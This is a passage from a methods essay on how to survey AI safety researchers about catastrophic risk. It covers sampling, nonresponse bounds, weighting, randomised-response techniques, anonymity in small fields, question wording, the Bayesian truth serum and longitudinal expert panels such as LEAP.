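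The organisers should then draw a random sample of about 400 people from the list instead of writing to everyone. If they emailed all 1,100 and a third replied, they would have 367 answers and not know what the other 733 people think. Following up with a sample of 400 until 300 reply would produce fewer answers but leave far less room for nonresponse bias. They should also sample separately by type of employer and by seniority, because the list includes so many recent fellows that a sample that ignored seniority could consist mostly of newcomers.

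### Finding people on no list

Some researchers, such as academics who do the same work under another label, will be missing from every record. The usual way to reach such people is respondent-driven sampling, which the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn developed in the 1990s to study people who inject drugs. A few known members of the group take the survey, and each gets perhaps three invitations to pass on to other members. Their recruits do the same, and so on for several rounds.

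Well-connected people are more likely to receive an invitation, so each respondent also says how many members of the group they know. An answer from someone who knows *d* members then gets a weight of 1/*d*. Suppose ten people take part. Five know 20 researchers each, and four of these five expect a catastrophe. The other five know only five researchers each, and one of them expects a catastrophe. The unweighted share is 50%, but the weighted share is

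(4 × 1/20 + 1 × 1/5) ÷ (5 × 1/20 + 5 × 1/5) = 0.4 ÷ 1.25 = 32%

This correction works only under strong assumptions. Everyone has to be reachable from everyone else through a chain of acquaintances, and acquaintance has to be mutual. People have to count their contacts correctly and pass invitations to a random selection of them. The sample also has to be a small part of the group, but in a field this size the chains would soon reach people who had already taken part.

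The assumption about random invitations is probably the least realistic, because people tend to invite friends, and friends often agree. Software could help by asking respondents to list their contacts and choosing among them at random. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same AI experts, let participants name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). This produced 172 more people to invite. The method isn't random, but it makes it harder for a panel to grow only among friends.

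Given these weaknesses, the referred people are best reported separately from the main sample. Their referrals can also be used to estimate how much of the field the list covers. Suppose respondents name 200 colleagues who meet the narrow definition, and 160 of them are already on the list. The list then covers about 80% of the field, so if it has 1,100 names, the field has roughly 1,375 people. True coverage is probably lower, because people tend to name well-known colleagues, who are also the easiest to find in records.

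### How many answers it takes

For a share, such as the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, the number of answers needed from a very large population is

*n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

Here 0.05 is the margin of error, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.25 is the variance of an evenly split question, which is the worst case. In a small population, each answer removes a noticeable part of the uncertainty, so the requirement falls to

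*n* = *n*₀ ÷ (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) ÷ *N*)

where *N* is the size of the field. With *N* = 1,100, this gives 285. If the field has grown to 2,000 people, it gives 323, so the uncertain headcount makes little difference.

Reporting technical and governance researchers separately requires a larger sample. With about 600 people in one group and 500 in the other, a margin of error of 5 points for each would take 235 + 218 = 453 responses. The February 2026 survey published responses from 59 people. Even if they had been a random sample of the field, the margin would have been about 12 points.

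### What the missing answers could hide

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw, and assumes that everyone drawn replies. To see what missing answers could do, write *r* for the response rate, *a* for the share of respondents who hold some view, and *b* for the share of nonrespondents who hold it. The share among everyone invited is

*r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Nobody knows *b*, but it must be between 0 and 1. So the true share lies between *ra* and *ra* + (1 − *r*), and the gap between these bounds is always 1 − *r*, the nonresponse rate.

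| Survey | Response rate | Distance between bounds | True share if half of respondents hold a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 survey of safety researchers | 56% | 44 points | 28–72% |
| 2021 survey of safety researchers | 38% | 62 points | 19–81% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 15% | 85 points | 8–92% |

More answers don't narrow these bounds unless the response rate rises too. The AI Impacts survey had 37 times as many respondents as the 2020 survey, but its bounds are almost twice as far apart. We can't calculate these bounds for AE Studio's survey because nobody knows how many people saw the link.

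Nonresponse is an even bigger problem for the median. If fewer than half of the people invited reply, the median for everyone invited could in principle be anything. More than half replied to the 2020 survey, so that median must lie between the eighth-lowest and the eighth-highest of the 75 answers.

These are worst cases, and nobody seriously thinks that every nonrespondent believes the same thing. AI Impacts applied the same kind of reasoning to the 5% of respondents who quit its 2023 survey partway. Even if they had been the least worried people, the median would still have been 5%, because so few people quit. For the 85% who never replied, AI Impacts had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the answers of people who had hardly thought about the subject.

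### Going back to the people who didn't reply

Surveyors would get better evidence by choosing some nonrespondents at random and trying much harder to reach them. AI Impacts has suggested a similar approach, paying some people much more than its usual $50 to see what difference this makes. For safety researchers, the second attempt could include a phone call, a five-minute version of the form and a $500 payment.

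Suppose 240 of the 400 people reply at first, and half of them put the risk at 25% or more. The organisers pick 80 of the other 160 at random, and 64 of these answer, of whom 30% put the risk that high. The estimate for the field is then

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%

The first 240 answers alone would have given 50%, which is 8 points too high if the estimate is right. Before the second round, the bounds were 30% and 70%. After it, the only missing answers are those of the fifth of nonrespondents who refused twice. They represent 8% of the sample, so the bounds narrow to about 40% and 48%.

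The random draw makes the bounds somewhat less exact, because each of the 64 late answers represents two and a half people. The margin of error around the 42% is about 5 points. It would have been about 7 points if only 40 people had been followed up and 32 had answered.

### Weighting by employer

Whatever the response rate, staff at some employers will reply more readily than staff at others. The organisers know from the list how many people work for each type of employer, so they can give extra weight to groups with lower response rates. Suppose company researchers are 40% of the field but only 20% of respondents, and that their mean estimate is 40%, compared with 25% for everyone else. Weighting raises the overall mean from 28% to 31%.

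A survey of the field is likely to include too few staff of the leading AI labs and too many people with ties to effective altruism. In LEAP's first survey, lab staff made up 18% of the people the organisers hoped to represent but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the people the organisers hoped to represent but 28% of respondents. The organisers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as having such ties. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances and found that their main results hardly changed.

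Weighting assumes that the company researchers who replied think like those who didn't. If cautious researchers don't reply because they fear their employer, doubling the weight of their bolder colleagues makes the error larger. Weighting should therefore follow the second round of invitations, not replace it. It also reduces precision somewhat. In the example, 300 weighted answers give about the same precision as 240 unweighted ones.

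### Getting honest answers about candour

The simplest way to test whether researchers are more worried in private than in public is to ask them for both the probability they believe and the one they would give a reporter who planned to quote them by name. The average difference would directly estimate how much they hold back. But this estimate would probably be too low, because researchers who are unwilling to be frank with the public may not be frank in a survey either.

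Two methods let people admit to something without the organisers learning who admitted it. Suppose 35% of researchers could truthfully say, "I have publicly described the risk from AI as lower than I believe it is."

In a list experiment, half of the respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this year", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group's average is 1.90 and the second group's is 2.25, the difference of 0.35 means the sensitive statement is true of 35% of respondents.

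Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, hides each answer behind chance. In one version, people use their mother's birthday. Those whose mother was born in January or February say "yes" whatever the truth, those whose mother was born in March or April say "no", and everyone else answers honestly. About a sixth of people therefore say "yes" automatically, and two thirds tell the truth. If 120 of 300 people (40%) say "yes", the true share is

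(40% − 16.7%) ÷ 0.667 = 35%

About a quarter of the people who said "yes" have never understated the risk, so a "yes" proves nothing about any one person.

| Method, with 300 respondents | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, if everyone is honest | 35% | 5 points |
| Randomised response | 35% | 8 points |
| List experiment | 35% | 23 points |

The margins leave out the small correction for the size of the field, and the last one assumes that the number of true statements has a standard deviation of 1. With that spread, a list experiment would need about 6,100 respondents to get the margin down to 5 points. That is several times the number of safety researchers in the world, so the method could only detect a very large effect here.

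Randomised response is feasible for one or two questions, but people have to understand the instructions, and some dislike answering "yes" untruthfully, even when the rules require it. For the probability of extinction, a direct question with good confidentiality is probably enough. Respondents in earlier surveys gave answers as high as 98%, so at least some people are willing to state extreme views.

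### Anonymity when everyone knows everyone

Removing names protects people much less in a survey of a field of 1,100 than in a national survey. Suppose the organisers record six types of employer, three levels of seniority, two kinds of work and three regions. That makes 108 combinations, with about ten people in each on average. Add two genders and three age groups, and there are 648 combinations, with an average of fewer than two people in each. Anyone with the data could pick out many of their colleagues.

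Averages can reveal individual answers too. Five respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey named MIRI, and he published their mean. Any four of them could have worked out the fifth person's answer by sharing their own.

To protect respondents' anonymity, the organisers should publish no figure for a group of fewer than ten people and should combine small employers into categories. AE Studio published the anonymised answers to its survey, which let readers find things its write-up had missed. As a compromise, the organisers could let outside researchers analyse the individual answers on a secure computer and take away only the results.

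The organisers also need to know who has replied so they can remind the rest. A university survey centre could keep the names and hand out random codes, while a separate team sees only the codes and answers. It would help if the centre, unlike Bensinger, had no known position on AI risk. In an informal test in 2022, AI Impacts got about the same response rates from invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, but the recipients were AI researchers in general, many of whom may not have heard of MIRI.

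### What to ask

The question at the 2026 Summit left guests to decide for themselves what "disempowerment" meant. A clearer question would ask respondents to divide 100% among outcomes by the end of 2100:

- AI causes human extinction.
- People survive, but permanently lose control to AI that ignores what they care about.
- People survive, and AI is permanently in charge but looks after what they care about.
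- A small group of people uses AI to hold power permanently.
- None of these happens.

Readers could then add up the outcomes they count as doom. The list should be tested the way AI Impacts does it, by having a few people fill in the form while explaining aloud what they think each question means. That would probably have exposed the problem with "disempowerment".

Asking respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes may lower their answers, as it seems to have done in the AI Impacts surveys. To test this, the survey should give a random half of respondents that question and the other half a plain question about extinction or loss of control by 2100. With 150 people in each half and a standard deviation of 25 points, the survey could detect a difference in means of about 6 points. The field is too small to split respondents among four versions.

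Wording can reverse a comparison between groups. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found in the 2022 AI Impacts data that academics were more worried than industry researchers when asked about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, but less worried when asked about humans failing to control AI.

Probabilities alone don't show why people disagree, so the survey should also ask whether respondents agree with specific claims, such as "today's alignment methods would be enough for AI that does research better than any human" or "people using AI to seize power are a greater danger than misaligned AI". Answers to these are probably more stable than a probability made up on the spot. Some claims should also be ones that will prove true or false within a year or two, so that the organisers can see who forecasts well.

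### Separating judgment from deference

Several of the senior people McLean interviewed thought that many in the field defer to a few leaders. If they are right, 300 answers may contain far fewer than 300 independent opinions. The form can measure this deference by asking each respondent for two estimates, one based only on the arguments they have examined themselves and one that takes everything into account, including the views of people they respect.

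For example, three researchers might put the risk at 2%, 10% and 60% on their own reasoning, and at 15%, 20% and 35% after considering their colleagues' views. The group looks much more united in the second set, and its median has doubled. A survey that asked for only one number would get a mixture of the two, because each respondent would choose which to give. The survey could also ask respondents to name up to three people who most influenced their estimate. If the same few names kept coming up, that would show that influence is concentrated.

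### Predictions and the truth serum

Each respondent should also predict how the others will answer, as in AE Studio's survey, but in percentages. The form could ask what share of researchers who meet the narrow definition will put the risk below 10%, between 10% and 50%, and above 50%. Respondents would then know exactly whose answers they are predicting, and the results would distinguish an evenly split field from an undecided one.

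In 2004, Dražen Prelec proposed using such predictions to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. His method is called the Bayesian truth serum. It gives each person a score for their own answer equal to

ln(actual share who gave that answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and ln is the natural logarithm. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Here is an invented example of the first part.

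| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 15% | 30% | +0.69 |
| 10–50% | 45% | 50% | +0.11 |
| Above 50% | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |

People who answered "below 10%" score highest because their answer was more common than the group predicted. This scoring encourages honesty because your own opinion is some evidence about what others think. Someone who puts the risk below 10% should expect that view to be more common than people who don't hold it would guess, so they should expect an honest answer to score well. The method relies on a reasonable form of the false consensus described earlier.

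Prelec's proof assumes a large group of people who start from the same background beliefs and differ only in what they infer from their own opinions. Safety researchers may not fit this assumption. Someone who thinks everybody overestimates how common her view is would expect an honest answer to score badly. Honesty also gives the best expected score only if others are honest, and few respondents would work out the mathematics for themselves. A $20 bonus won't persuade someone to risk their job, and the score doesn't show whether a belief is correct.

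The predictions are worth collecting anyway, since they show how well researchers know their own field's views. The organisers could offer the bonus to a random half of respondents. If the two halves gave similar answers, either there was little dishonesty or the bonus was too weak to reduce it.

### Asking outsiders what the field believes

The organisers also have to survey people outside the field to find out how much fame distorts perceptions of it. They could ask journalists, legislative staff, AI researchers who don't work on safety, and members of the public to answer the same prediction questions as the safety researchers. A sample of about 385 people from each large group would give each reported percentage a margin of error of 5 points.

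If outsiders guessed wrong, the survey could help to show why. Three additions would separate the explanations discussed earlier:

- Some questions should be about unrelated professions whose true figures are known. If people's guesses there are just as far off, much of the error is ordinary bad guessing.
- A random half should first read about campaigners against AI, and the other half about machine learning professors. If this changes their guesses about safety researchers, the comparison group matters, as the representativeness model predicts.
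- Everyone should name the people they associate with AI safety. If those who name Eliezer Yudkowsky guess higher than those who name Sam Altman, that would fit an effect of exposure, though people also choose whom they listen to.

The main survey should include all of the 30 or so safety researchers whom the news media mention most, rather than sampling them at random. Their private answers would show whether visible figures are more extreme than their colleagues. The organisers would have to be careful when publishing an average weighted by media attention, because if one person has 60% of the attention, the average would nearly reveal their answer.

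### A standing panel

A single survey goes out of date quickly, and two surveys with different respondents are difficult to compare, as the 2020 and 2021 results showed. The alternative is to survey the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has surveyed its LEAP panel about once a month since June 2025.

LEAP's organisers wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They approached highly cited computer scientists and economists, technical staff at AI companies, researchers at think tanks, and people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. Of the 4,013 people in the sampling frame, 280 (7%) completed at least one of the first three surveys. Referrals and other sources brought the number of experts on the panel to 339. LEAP also included 60 "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments,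 and 1,400 members of the public.

A response rate of 7% puts the worst-case bounds 93 points apart, further than for AI Impacts. The panel's median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accurate forecasts. Even so, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by 4% between the second and third. A safety panel that lost members at the same rates would need to start with 386 to have 285 in the third wave.

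A panel surveys the same people more than once, so a shift in their average answer means that some of them changed their minds, not that different people answered. In spring 2026, the organisers repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

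In the same wave, the median LEAP expert gave about 2050 as the year when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The leaders at the February 2026 Summit had a median of 2033, although their definition included physical jobs and LEAP's did not. LEAP's definition is stricter in requiring the AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation. The LEAP panel also includes many economists and policy experts who don't work on safety.

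In the next wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes, the organisers asked about AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The outcome, date and condition are all clear, unlike in most p(doom) figures. The next wave was about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. A panel of safety researchers should get such questions too, because people who expect great danger may also expect great benefits,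 and a survey about danger alone would miss this.

Short-term forecasts let the organisers check early who forecasts well. In the spring 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so any lower forecast was already wrong.

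### The 2025 correction

The LEAP organisers' wish to score every forecast also led to a mistake. They asked what percentage of the panel's members would say, in 2030, that "rapid" AI progress best described what had happened. When the first results came out in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues misreported the average expert's answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress by 2030.

The two numbers can be very different. Imagine an expert who thinks there is only a 5% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to see it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction is

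0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

So 23% could come from someone who considers rapid progress very unlikely, or from someone who gives it a 23% chance and expects the whole panel to judge correctly.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained it in detail in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Some respondents probably gave their own probability and others a prediction about the panel, so nobody can say exactly what the 23% measures. The institute corrected the report's wording.

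Its staff sensibly asked the question that way because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also pointed out, and titotal accepted, that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. He proposed asking separately for each expert's own probability, the panel's most likely verdict, and how many members would agree with the expert. Most readers want the first answer, though it can't be scored.

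A survey of safety researchers would face the same risk because it would also ask about both beliefs and predictions. The two kinds of question should be on separate pages, each with a reminder of whose view the questions are about, and the published results should include the exact wording of the questions.

A safety panel would also need new members every year, because the field is growing fast. Suppose the original members keep a mean estimate of 34%, and newcomers with a mean of 24% come to make up half the field. The field's mean falls to 29%, although nobody has changed their mind. Surveyors can distinguish this from researchers becoming less worried only if they follow the original members and add a random sample of newcomers.
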